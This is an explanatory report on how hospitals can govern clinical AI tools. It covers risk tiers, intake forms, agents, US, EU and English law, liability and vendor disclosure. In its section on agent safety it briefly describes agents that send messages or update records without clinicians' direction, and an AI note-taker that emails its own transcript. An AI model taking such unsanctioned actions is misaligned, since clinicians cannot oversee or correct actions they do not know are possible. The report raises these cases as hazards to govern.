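A larger survey, reported in *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support* (Carter, 2026), covered 1,136 US nurses from a commercial online panel in June and July 2026. About 65% had used a generative AI tool for work in the previous year, but this includes tools their employers had approved, so it is not a rate of unapproved use. Managers and advanced practice nurses were over-represented compared with the national workforce. The answers about policy are more useful to a committee, because a ban or an approved list can do little to guide a nurse who doesn't know it exists. Of the nurses surveyed, 47% said their workplace had a policy on AI in patient care, 32.5% said it had none, and 20.5% didn't know.

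The Swedish study can't show how common unapproved tools are, because only physicians who already used AI could take part and the survey had no question about unapproved tools. Its 357 responses also date from the winter of 2023–24. The researchers noticed the unapproved tools while coding the answers, then restarted the coding. The study does show why physicians used them. They wanted second opinions on difficult diagnoses and help with messages to patients, documentation and keeping up with research, and they said the tools filled gaps in the hospital's own systems.

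The most quotable numbers come from vendors. Imprivata, which sells login and access software, surveyed 250 US health care leaders, and 72% said their organisations deployed AI tools or agents without formal IT approval at least occasionally, according to Brinsa. That figure does not distinguish an organisation with one stray tool from one where this happens every week. Imprivata argues that such deployments pose serious security risks, which it sells products to reduce, according to Gliadkovskaya's *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (2026). Paubox, an email security company, asked 151 healthcare leaders about software that staff had written with AI coding assistants. Seventy percent had found such a tool handling patient data without IT or security knowing, although nearly nine in ten said staff always or usually review this kind of code before it goes live.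 Both surveys count the organisations that have had the problem but do not show how many employees cause it.

These figures can't support a national rate, but a committee would be unwise to assume its hospital is an exception. North Country combines policies with technical safeguards that stop staff from entering patient data into public AI tools. This protects privacy but doesn't prevent wrong answers to questions that contain no patient data, the kind many of the hospitalists seem to ask OpenEvidence. Rader and Brownstein (2026), in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, argue that hospitals have to review tools faster as well as govern them openly. The Swedish answers support this argument. If physicians turn to ChatGPT for patient letters, the committee learns that the hospital lacks an approved tool for writing them. Staff will tell the committee more if reporting a tool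 doesn't lead straight to a reprimand.

### The inventory and the intake form

CHAI advises health centres to begin their AI policy with an inventory of the tools already in use, and to keep a separate inventory of vendors. Under Nebraska's policy, each entry records the type of AI and the kind of work the tool does, such as documentation or billing. It also names the tool's IT owner, its business owner and any body that makes decisions about it. An entry with only one of these owners soon goes out of date, because the IT owner knows when the software changes and the business owner knows whether anyone still uses it.

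New tools are added to the inventory through the intake form. The table below uses the fields from North Country's form, filled in for an ambient scribe.

| Field | What the scribe's sponsor would enter |
|---|---|
| Name and vendor | The product and the company that sells it |
| AI functionality | Drafts a note from a recorded visit, plus any other function, such as queueing orders |
| Expected benefits | Less time spent on notes, with a figure that the committee can check later |
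| Potential risks | Omitted symptoms, invented statements, recordings stored outside the hospital |
| Patient or personal data | The whole recorded conversation |
| Data sources | The microphone alone, or the patient's chart as well |
| Integration needs | Whether the software files the draft in the chart or the doctor pastes it in |
| Human oversight | Who reads the draft, and whether they must do so before it enters the chart |
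| Business owner | A named manager who reports results to the committee |
| Cost and documentation | Licences and staff time; the vendor's test reports |

The list has no separate field for the patients a tool is meant for, though this information can matter a great deal. The AMA's *Right processes, people are critical to health AI implementation* describes a clinician who recognized that an AI assessment of a child was wrong. The tool had not been tested on children, and whoever set it up had forgotten to restrict it to adults. If the sponsor had entered "adults only" at intake, someone would have had a reason to check the display settings.

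CHAI has drafted a common set of questions for vendors, so that they can answer once for many hospitals. According to CHAI's *Cross-Cutting Work Groups*, the group condensed more than 800 questions from health systems' real questionnaires into 57 plain yes-or-no statements, which it calls controls. They fall into eleven domains:

- clinical safety and effectiveness
- the quality and origin of data
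- fairness
- governance and oversight
- measured impact and return on investment
- legal compliance
- validation and performance monitoring
- security and access
- reliability
- transparency
- fit with users and their workflow

Sixteen controls apply to every vendor, and the tool's risk tier determines how many of the other 41 apply. A hospital therefore has to sort the tool before it knows what else to ask. Vendors can easily answer "yes", so each control needs evidence, and CHAI groups the documents that vendors already hold into 13 evidence packages. CHAI still has to pilot the draft with pairs of vendors and health systems, and will measure whether the evidence is sufficient and how long reviews take. If staff built the tool, its sponsor would have to answer in place of a vendor.

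### Sorting by patient, data and human check

The third version of CHAI's risk tool rates a proposed use as low, medium or high on a series of "risk modifiers". Heldenberg (2026), in *CHAI's Risk Categorization Tool (v3) Scores AI on 19 Named Risk Modifiers*, counts nine for patient safety and ten for technology and data, and says the tool gives no overall score. He says even one high rating should prompt a deeper review, for which CHAI has not yet published a method. Heldenberg runs a company that sells AI interpreting to hospitals, so his customers may use the tool to assess his product.

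CHAI's July 2026 slides define three of the modifiers, using the second version's wording. Distance from the patient is rated low risk for back-office work, medium for indirect uses such as scheduling, and high when a professional uses the output in clinical judgment or the tool deals with patients directly. The human-in-the-loop rating is low risk if a relevant expert always reviews the output before anyone acts on it, medium if review is optional, and high if there is no review. Data transparency is rated high risk when the hospital has neither access to the training data nor details about it. Many products built on a commercial LLM would rate high unless the vendor shares something about the data, so this modifier does little to distinguish a scribe from a meeting summariser.

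Stanford University sorts mainly by what a system can do and which data it touches. Under Stanford University's *Know Your Risks*, a low-risk system handles only low-risk data, for internal use, and can only read, search or summarise. A moderate one makes limited use of other software within a set workflow. A high-risk one can change sensitive data, work across record systems without human oversight, or take actions that are hard to reverse. Applying both sets of definitions to four common tools gives these ratings:

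| Tool | CHAI: distance from patient | CHAI: human in the loop | Stanford: tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser for staff meetings that don't discuss patients | Low | Low, if someone checks each summary before it goes out | Low |
| Ambient scribe whose notes a doctor signs | High | Low | Moderate or high |
| Chatbot that answers patients' medical questions | High | High | Moderate or high |
| Agent that places orders once a doctor has signed them | High | Low | High |

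The summariser is the simplest case unless someone uses it in a meeting about patients. Stanford would then no longer put it in the low tier, because it would be handling patient data. A summariser that emails its own transcript, as the Ontario note-taker did, would rate high on CHAI's human-in-the-loop modifier.

The scribe rates high on one of CHAI's modifiers and low on another. Keeping the ratings separate is useful because an average of "medium" would hide that the tool's safety depends almost entirely on the doctor's reading of the draft. The low rating holds only if doctors review the draft properly rather than scan it quickly and sign. Stanford's definitions overlap for this tool, because filing a draft in the chart is both a limited step in a set workflow and a change to patient data.

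Hospitals also treat the doctor's signature differently. Nebraska requires disclosure of patient-facing AI, which it defines as content that reaches a patient "without substantive clinician modification". A note that a clinician has reviewed and approved falls outside that definition, so the policy doesn't require staff to tell the patient about the scribe. North Country's consent rule applies whether or not a doctor signs the note, because it also covers the recording.

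The two schemes can rate the same chatbot differently. Stanford lists customer service chatbots as moderate risk, but CHAI's human-in-the-loop modifier makes a chatbot high-risk if nobody reviews its answers, even if it only tells visitors where to park. CHAI's rating for scheduling is also unclear. The slides list scheduling as a medium distance from the patient, but Heldenberg reports that the worked example in the third version rates it low. CHAI (2026) says that the tool doesn't assume a fixed level of risk and that organisations should consider their own tolerance, so two hospitals can fill it in correctly and still treat the same chatbot differently.

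A product's name is therefore a poor guide to its tier. Hughes (2026) reports in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that the institute is extending an AI voice agent on that line to all eight of its North Carolina locations. In a pilot, the share of calls that went directly to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds. A committee would need to know what happens to the calls that no longer go directly to nurses before it could assign the agent a tier. If the agent takes a message that a nurse reads within minutes, a person still makes the clinical decision, but if it tells a caller on chemotherapy that a fever can wait, the patient may act on advice that nobody has checked.

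### Agents and the actions they can take

The committee also needs a list of the actions an agent may take. Josephson gives the example of an agent that handles incoming referrals. Staff might call this automated intake, but the agent reads each document, suggests where to send it, adds the details to a queue and updates a record. A staff member who notices a wrong suggestion can fix it in a moment, but a wrong update may mislead everyone who later opens the record.

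The AMA's classification of AI for its medical billing codes has three levels of autonomy, which depend on what the physician must do. At Level I, the AI offers options and a physician must act to carry them out. At Level II, the AI starts the action and gives an alert or a chance to override it. At Level III, the AI starts the action and the physician must take the initiative to contest it. An agent that leaves orders waiting for a signature is at Level I, the lowest. Stanford's tiers also depend on the agent's access to patient data and the damage it could do if the physician's check failed, and they put the same agent in the highest tier.

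Staff can undo some actions only for a limited time, which can't be determined from the physician's role or the tool's access. A doctor can cancel an order for a blood test until someone draws the blood, and a drug order until a nurse gives the dose. It is therefore useful for an intake form to record how long staff have to reverse each action and who would notice in time. Stanford advises requiring human approval for external communications, spending, deletions, changes to permissions and updates to official records. Systems in its high tier also need an annual review and a tested way to shut them off.

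An agent's risk also depends on whose login it uses. Stanford separates assistants that act under one person's credentials from workflow agents that use a department's credentials. With a personal assistant, the main danger is that data leave the institution. A workflow agent often has wider privileges and can repeat one mistake across many records. Agents that deal with outsiders, including patients, are another category and need disclosure, continuous monitoring and a named person on call.

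*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes two hazards that requiring a human signature may not remove. An agent working in the background may act on a chart that has changed since the agent read it. Clinicians may also discover afterwards that the agent sent a message or updated a list without their direction. The guide treats this as a safety event even when the action was correct, because people can't oversee actions they don't know are possible. An agent that places orders should at least recheck the chart immediately before it acts and show the doctor which information it used.

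### Fast-track review

If the committee fully reviewed every scheduling tool, it would have less time for scribes and agents. North Country avoids this by fast-tracking administrative tools that play no part in decisions about care. Stanford lets the owners of low-risk systems complete a self-deployment checklist, although outside products still need a data risk assessment. *Project Management and AI Portfolio Governance*, a guide for academic medical centres, requires legal, security and clinical leaders to sign off on the most serious proposals. It also requires a named champion at every tier, so that even a fast-tracked tool has someone responsible for it.

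Labelling a tool "administrative" describes what its sponsor intends, but users may do something else with it. *Uses of generative AI by non-clinician staff at an academic medical center* (Black, Haberkorn and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,503 conversations with a secure chatbot at Stanford's children's hospital. More than half concerned emails and documents, but 5.9%, or at least 1,500 conversations, were medical questions. One user listed a patient's three seizure drugs and symptoms and asked for possible diagnoses. About 98% of users with a known role counted as non-clinicians, but that group included nurses, and the researchers think some of the medical questions came from the few clinicians or from staff doing insurance work. The hospital could see this only because it kept logs. A committee could make similar logs a condition of fast-track approval for any general chatbot.

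Billing tools are a less obvious problem because they can affect care while working as intended. UChicago Medicine uses AI to find charts that may not record how ill a patient is, and its documentation staff start with those. In the Healthcare Financial Management Association's *Artificial Intelligence*, the hospital's chief analytics officer credits this work with improving how it records expected mortality and its case mix index, a measure of how complex its patients are. Better documentation has also helped clinical teams use prediction tools in the record system to choose which patients need attention first.

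An error can reach patient care by the same route. If a billing tool suggests kidney failure on weak evidence and a busy doctor accepts it, the diagnosis stays in the chart. The next doctor may lower a drug dose because of it, and a predictive model may count it as a risk factor. The diagnosis may also raise the hospital's payment, so the finance department has little reason to question it. UChicago's tool points staff to specific evidence, which makes a weak suggestion easier to reject.

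A tool that suggests diagnoses for billing could qualify for fast-track review if the only test is whether it makes decisions about care. The committee should also check whether a tool can change a patient's record or prompt someone else to change it. A scheduling reminder would still qualify, but the billing tool would go to the committee's clinicians.

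## What the law asks of developers, vendors and institutions

The laws that apply to a tool depend on its purpose, who acts on its output and where the institution is, not on the risk tier a committee assigns. In the US, an ambient scribe that only drafts notes can reach a hospital without a regulator examining it. In England, the vendor and the hospital must each write a safety case for the same product.

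### When US law treats software as a medical device

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016, Congress took some decision support for health professionals out of that definition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions that such software must meet to stay outside it:

- It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern such as a heart trace.
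- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails any one of these criteria is still a device. A sepsis alarm fails the last two, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a decision that clinicians must make quickly. Software that makes recommendations to patients fails the third, because its user isn't a professional. A chatbot that advises patients on treatment therefore meets the definition of a device, although the FDA has separate policies of not regulating some low-risk patient software.

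The FDA loosened its reading of these conditions in January 2026. In its 2022 guidance, the agency expected software to offer more than one recommendation (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). It now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, provided that only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. The new guidance doesn't define that term. The FDA made the change without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for revisions of this size. The current text, dated 29 January, adds only a minor correction.

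The FDA's own examples show how a small addition can bring a tool back under its oversight:

| Tool for professionals | FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | FDA oversight continues |
|---|---|---|
| Heart risk | Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
| Antibiotic choice | Recommends one drug from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
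| Back pain | Assigns patients with chronic pain to one care pathway | Recommends a pathway for acute pain after an injury |
| Radiology report | Drafts a summary and a diagnostic recommendation from the radiologist's findings | Also analyses the image to produce the findings |

The guidance mentions neither ambient scribes nor language models. Its closest example is the radiology report, where software turns a professional's findings into a draft that the professional must review, revise and finalise. A scribe that only writes up the visit does less, because it makes no recommendations. But each added feature has to be assessed separately. If the scribe starts to suggest diagnoses, that function has to meet all four conditions. If it listens to a patient's cough for signs of bronchitis, it is a device, because the FDA lists a nearly identical product among its examples.

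The fourth condition is probably the hardest for a product built on an LLM to meet. The FDA recommends telling clinicians enough about the data behind a tool for them to judge whether those data represent their own patients. One of its examples is a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The program is still a device, partly because clinicians can't see how those cases were distributed by site, breast density or ethnicity, or which variables led to a recommendation. Few vendors could supply that kind of detail about a commercial LLM. There is a better case that a tool meets the condition if it shows the guideline passage behind each answer, but the guidance doesn't settle whether that is enough. A committee can at least ask the vendor to explain whether each function meets each of the four conditions, and why.

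"Enforcement discretion", the FDA's term for not enforcing its rules, doesn't change a product's legal status. The product may still be a device, and the agency could later decide to enforce the rules. In *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input* (2026), the American Hospital Association gives this as its reason for asking the FDA to make the single-recommendation policy permanent. Until then, a vendor's statement that its product "doesn't need FDA clearance" could mean that the law excludes the product or only that the FDA has chosen not to act. Either way, the agency hasn't checked whether the product works.

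*Addressing the “elephant in the room” of AI clinical decision support* (Zhang, Mattie and colleagues, 2022) describes uneven FDA oversight of predictive AI. Three products that warned of kidney injury or other deterioration were under FDA oversight, while the Epic Sepsis Model did a similar job in hundreds of hospitals with no visible regulatory scrutiny. When outside researchers tested the Epic model, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its positive predictions were correct. The FDA now lists sepsis alerts as devices, but a committee still has to ask whether the alert it is considering has clearance.

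Device law places most duties on the manufacturer. Hospitals must tell the manufacturer when a device may have caused a death or serious injury, and must also report deaths to the FDA. If an AI scribe isn't a device, these duties don't cover a harmful note it writes, so the hospital's own incident system may hold the only record of it.

### The FDA's plans for generative AI

The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, but most don't use generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on those that do. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the two scales it proposes for rating risk. One runs from software that only informs to software that acts on its own, and the other measures the harm that could follow from relying on a wrong output. The discussion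 paper doesn't settle which generative functions count as devices. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the discussion paper is neither draft guidance nor a change of policy.

The paper would keep vendors responsible for their devices, even when another company trains and updates the underlying model. It suggests that reviewers should evaluate the final product "as configured and intended to be deployed", not just the model, according to RAPS's *FDA Seeks Feedback on Framework for Regulating GenAI Devices*. A model's developer could choose to file information about it with the FDA, and vendors could refer to that file with the developer's permission. But the file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes, and the vendor would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective.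 The FDA also asked how vendors could detect and respond to model updates, including through contracts.

The FDA also asked what health systems should be responsible for after deployment, according to Digital Health Insights. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but wants the FDA to leave out software that falls outside the legal definition of a device. Covington expects formal policy to take months or years, so for now committees will be deciding on these tools without it.

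### Discrimination through a decision tool

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which include nearly every US hospital. A 2024 federal rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", meaning anything, automated or not, that a hospital uses to support clinical decisions. Since May 2025, hospitals must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

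These duties fall on the institution that uses the tool. A vendor that receives no federal health funding has no duty under the rule, even if its training data caused the problem. When the government issued the rule, it said that in judging whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable, it would consider the hospital's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had told it about possible discrimination, and whether it had a process for evaluating tools. A working approval committee and the questions it put to the vendor are therefore part of a hospital's defence. Separate federal rules cover what makers of certified health software must disclose.

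The rule suits risk scores better than scribes. If a kidney function formula includes race, a reviewer can find it on the list of inputs. A scribe has no field for race, but its speech recognition may make more errors with some patients' speech, as earlier studies of home-health visits found. The required search for sensitive inputs could miss these errors. The general ban might still apply if the worse notes led clinicians to make worse decisions. To find the problem, a committee has to compare notes across groups of patients.

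### State laws on AI in care

State laws mostly regulate what patients are told about AI and what a professional must do. They differ enough that a health system with clinics in several states may need several versions of one workflow.

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers messages about a patient's clinical information that a health provider creates with generative AI. Each message must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. Nebraska Medicine's policy similarly exempts text that a clinician has substantively changed. Another California law, AB 489, prohibits AI products from implying that a licensed professional is giving the advice. It applies to both the companies that develop these products and the organisations that deploy them.

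Texas gives less weight than California to a professional's review. Under SB 1188, a practitioner who uses AI for diagnosis must both review the records it creates and tell the patient about the AI. HB 149, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose AI used in a health service or treatment, normally no later than the day of the service. If a doctor has reviewed an AI-generated message to a patient, it may therefore need no AI notice in California but still need one in Texas.

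A 2025 Illinois law bars AI from conducting psychotherapy or making therapeutic decisions on its own. Therapists may use AI for support work such as preparing notes, but if they record or transcribe the session, they need the client's written consent first. A committee that approved one AI scribe for a whole Illinois health system would need a separate consent step for the system's therapists.

Older privacy laws also apply. Some states require everyone in a private conversation to agree before anyone records it. Patients have already sued organisations that used AI scribes, alleging that they failed to obtain consent, according to Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *AI Is Scrubbing In* (2026). A hospital could face such a claim even if the scribe's notes were perfect, which is a good reason to settle consent before the pilot starts.

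### The European Union's AI Act

Under the AI Act, the provider is the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. For an AI scribe, the vendor is normally the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The developer of the underlying LLM has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. Since August 2025, these have included documenting the model's capabilities and limits for companies that build it into their own systems. Developers don't have to give this documentation to a hospital that buys the finished scribe, so the hospital has to get the information through the vendor.

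Most of the other duties apply only to high-risk systems. A medical tool is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside body's assessment, or if it has a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as triage of emergency patients. As Zhang and colleagues point out, EU device law is stricter than US law about decision support, placing software that influences treatment decisions in at least class IIa, which requires an outside assessment. A scribe that only drafts notes may meet neither condition, depending on what its vendor says it is for.

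The high-risk duties don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Annex III systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI that is part of a regulated product has until 2 August 2028, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain the duties of both deployers and providers. In December 2026, a hospital in Amsterdam still works under device law and data protection law, and has a year or more to prepare for the high-risk duties.

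When the duties apply, providers will have to manage risks throughout a system's life, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Article 26 gives deployers a shorter list:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it
- make sure that input data are relevant and representative, as far as the deployer controls them
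- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider if it appears to pose a risk
- report serious incidents
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where the deployer controls them
- tell workers before using the system in their workplace

The third and fourth duties imply some local checking, because a committee couldn't carry them out without knowing how its own data differ from what the provider expected. But nothing on this list requires a hospital to repeat the provider's tests.

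Article 27 also requires public bodies, and private organisations providing public services, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using most Annex III systems. They must describe who the system will affect, how it could harm them, how staff will oversee it and what happens if something goes wrong. The article doesn't cover tools that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. A public hospital would therefore need the assessment for software that ranks patients in its emergency department, but not for software that looks for tumours on scans.

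A hospital can also take on the provider's duties, usually without meaning to. Under Article 25, this happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The last is the easiest to do with an LLM. Suppose a hospital licenses a general chatbot for drafting letters, and a department writes a prompt that makes it sort emergency patients by urgency. The hospital now has all of a provider's duties, even though nobody has changed the model. The original supplier must normally help by providing information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Prompts are therefore a matter for the committee, and a condition such as "no use for triage" has legal as well as clinical value.

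### England's paired safety standards

England has two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for the manufacturer and DCB0160 for the health organisation that deploys it. They predate LLMs and divide the work more explicitly than the US rules or the AI Act do.

The manufacturer and the hospital must each appoint a registered clinician with training in risk management as clinical safety officer. Each keeps a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, how serious and likely it is, and what reduces the risk. Each then writes a safety case arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable. The manufacturer's log and safety case cover the product itself, while the hospital's cover the product as its own staff will use it.

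Suppose a scribe omits an allergy from a draft note. Under DCB0129, the vendor records the omission as a hazard, estimates how often it happens, and describes its controls, such as a prompt that asks the doctor to check allergies. The vendor doesn't have to know how busy each clinic is. Under DCB0160, the hospital takes over that entry and assesses whether the control will work in its clinics, without having to work out why the model omits allergies. If its doctors sign drafts after a quick scan, the vendor's control is weaker than the safety case states, and the hospital needs to add its own.

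Device law also applies. Under NHS England's guidance on AI scribes, a product that uses generative AI to summarise a visit is likely to be a medical device. A US vendor that also sells its scribe in England may therefore describe it as a device there but not in the US.

The hospital's safety case can be no better than the information the vendor provides. If the vendor has seen an error elsewhere but leaves it out of the hazard log, the hospital may discover the error only when it affects its own patients. The arrangement also takes staff time on both sides, and a small practice may struggle to spare a trained clinician. Still, a US committee could use the method without a change in the law by asking the vendor for a hazard log and adding a column for local controls.

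### Who is liable when a drafted note harms a patient

If an AI scribe records the wrong dose of a heart drug, the doctor signs the note, and a colleague prescribes from it, the patient could try to hold the doctor, hospital, vendor or developer liable. Courts have decided very little about AI in care, and *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* describes formal precedent as scarce. Much of lawyers' advice to hospitals therefore applies older cases to new facts.

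The law is clearest about doctors. According to the surgical white paper, courts have held doctors liable for relying on wrong guidelines or faulty diagnostic software, reasoning that a physician must verify critical information. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman applies the same principle to AI scribes, arguing that a doctor who signs a chart without correcting an invented detail is liable. This is the firm's reading of existing doctrine, and the firm cites no decided scribe case to support it. The reading is probably right, since reviewing the draft is the one safeguard that everyone has told doctors to provide.

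A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of doctors it employs, and it can also be liable for its own. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), which did not involve AI, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that hospitals' own duties to patients include maintaining safe equipment and adopting adequate policies. According to the white paper, a hospital could be negligent if it uses an unverified AI tool, and could breach its duty to provide safe equipment if it neglects updates or keeps a tool that performs badly.

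If courts agree, the committee's minutes would help the hospital if they show that members tested the scribe and required training, but would help the patient if they show that members found dosing errors and an executive then waived their conditions. A hospital with no record would have trouble showing that it had reviewed the tool at all, though some hospitals may conclude that writing less down is safer. Hooper Lundy & Bookman report that professional liability insurers have already begun to ask about AI governance and physician training when they decide on cover.

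The white paper also lists possible claims against vendors and developers for defective design, inadequate testing or failure to warn, such as when a vendor knew that its tool was untested in children and didn't tell buyers. US courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, which makes such claims harder. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a companion chatbot to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, but the parties later agreed to settle before any verdict on whether the chatbot was defective. In a hospital, the vendor can also argue that a trained professional reviewed and signed the draft. Disclaimers and indemnities in contracts may also shift the cost between vendor and hospital.

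The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, will make European law clearer. It counts software as a product, and both the maker of the finished product and the maker of a defective component can be liable for injuries. In principle, the LLM's developer could therefore be liable as well as the scribe's vendor. Patients won't have to prove negligence, but they will still have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Courts can give them some help where the technical evidence is too complex. It is unclear how courts will decide whether a single bad sentence is a defect.

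Refusing to follow an AI tool may not protect a doctor either. The white paper cites a survey in which members of the public judged hypothetical cases of harm. They judged doctors who rejected an AI's advice to depart from standard care no more favorably than doctors who accepted it. Jurors, who hear evidence, might judge differently.

### Who should do the validating

None of these laws fully settles how much testing an institution should do itself. RAPS reports that FDA advisers debated whether manufacturers or health systems should be accountable for generative AI devices. One of them, Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo, thought local governance probably mattered more than national because "value sets are often local".

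The argument for local validation is that only the institution can observe certain things, such as how carefully its doctors read the model's drafts. Hooper Lundy & Bookman add that a model trained on unrepresentative data can lead to misdiagnosis and unequal care, so a hospital has to check that the model suits the community it serves. The hospital also owes the patient a duty of care and can switch the tool off the same day.

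Zhang and colleagues take this furthest by proposing that regulators approve organisations instead of examining every decision support tool. A hospital and its software supplier would have to show reliable infrastructure, a responsive working relationship, quality systems, trained staff and open reporting of results. They could then deploy tools themselves. This would spare regulators thousands of separate reviews and suit hospitals that keep adjusting their own models. The proposal's weak point, as Zhang and colleagues recognise, is that hospitals with less money and expertise might not qualify, and their patients would miss out.

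The American Hospital Association argues in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) that the companies that make and sell AI tools should be responsible for how well those tools keep working. Hospitals can't see inside the models, which makes flaws hard to find. Rural and safety-net hospitals may have no staff for governance or monitoring, and many have not deployed AI as a result. The association wants standards for device vendors that set performance measures, thresholds for further evaluation, and rules for telling users how a tool is performing. According to MedTech Dive, other medical groups also told the FDA that reporting was the manufacturers' job, while device companies opposed new requirements and patients asked for stronger reporting.

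The hospitals have a good point, because a vendor can notice much more easily than any single committee that a new model version omits more symptoms everywhere. But in the same letter, the association asks the FDA to exempt decision support and administrative tools from the new standards, arguing that the law already excludes many of them and that some are built for only a few months' use. No regulator reviews these tools, so exempting their vendors from monitoring standards would leave the checking to the hospitals that the association says are unable to do it.

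Hospitals that build their own models are developer, vendor and institution at once. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has proposed that Congress write a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use, which would regulate them without treating them as commercial devices. Three experts supported the plan in RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. It would help large research hospitals more than a rural hospital that buys all its models.

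The English division of responsibility seems the fairest of these arrangements. The vendor shows what the product does and how it fails, and the institution shows that its own staff and safeguards can cope with those failures. US law doesn't require vendors to provide this evidence for software outside the device definition, so a committee has to ask for it and refuse to buy if the answer is poor. A large health system can do that and can also afford to run its own tests. Hooper Lundy & Bookman advise including the cost of those tests in the purchase price from the start. A 25-bed hospital can still monitor whether its doctors correct the AI scribe's drafts, but it will rarely have enough notes to tell whether an update made the scribe worse.

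## What the vendor must disclose and promise

A committee needs a file on a product before it tests anything, because members can't design a useful test without knowing what the product is for and where it has already failed. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool for its intended use, how they checked it for bias, and whether they will tune it or validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. A vendor can reply to all of this without giving much away. For an ambient scribe, good and evasive answers might look like this:

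| Item | Good answer | Evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intended and excluded uses | Adult outpatient visits in English or Spanish; not for children, psychotherapy or visits with an interpreter | "Supports clinicians in every specialty" |
| Underlying model and version | The speech recogniser and the LLM, each with its developer, exact version and the date it went into use | "Proprietary AI" or "a leading language model" |
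| Test results | Omissions and invented statements per note, the number of visits, who the patients were and who counted the errors | "98% accurate" |
| Known failures | A dated list, with how often each one happens and what the vendor has done about it | "Clinicians should review all output" |
| Data flows and retention | Every company that receives the audio, transcript or note, where it stores them, when it deletes them and whether it trains on them | "We comply with HIPAA" |
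| Security review | An outside tester's report, with its date, its scope and the problems still open | A certificate that doesn't cover the scribe |
| Subcontractors | Names, what each one does, and notice before any change | "Trusted partners" |

Most of the evasive answers vendors give could be true. For example, a vendor that truthfully says it complies with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, may still be free to train a model on de-identified visit notes. HIPAA protects identifiable patient data, but the Joint Commission and CHAI point out that it no longer applies once someone has properly removed the identifying details. A committee that objects to such training has to ask about it separately.

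Vendors sometimes have good reasons not to name the model publicly. The choice may be a trade secret, or the product may switch between several models. But they can usually give the name in confidence, and a vendor that still can't may not know exactly what it is running. Developers often offer a model both as a fixed, dated version and under a general name that points to the newest version. A vendor that uses the general name gets a new model whenever the developer updates it, without deciding to change anything.

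A vendor that reports an accuracy figure should describe the patients it was measured on. DIHI's *Model Facts* (2025), a label template from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, has separate rows for a prospective local test, an outside group of patients and the target population. The vendor can leave the local row blank, since the hospital fills it in from its own testing. But if the vendor offers one overall figure and can't say which row it belongs in, the committee learns very little from it.

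Members should also ask how the vendor gets paid. In WISeR, a Medicare pilot, six vendors use AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance, and they are paid partly from the savings on denials. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests the AI had not. The payment scheme may not be the cause, because a cautious system would also pass doubtful requests to a person. Still, a committee would want to know about the scheme before reading the vendor's accuracy figures.

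### CHAI's applied model card

CHAI's applied model card is a standard form for much of this information. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, compares the card to a nutrition label and intends health systems to use it when making purchases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The organization rolling out AI ‘nutrition labels’ for healthcare*.

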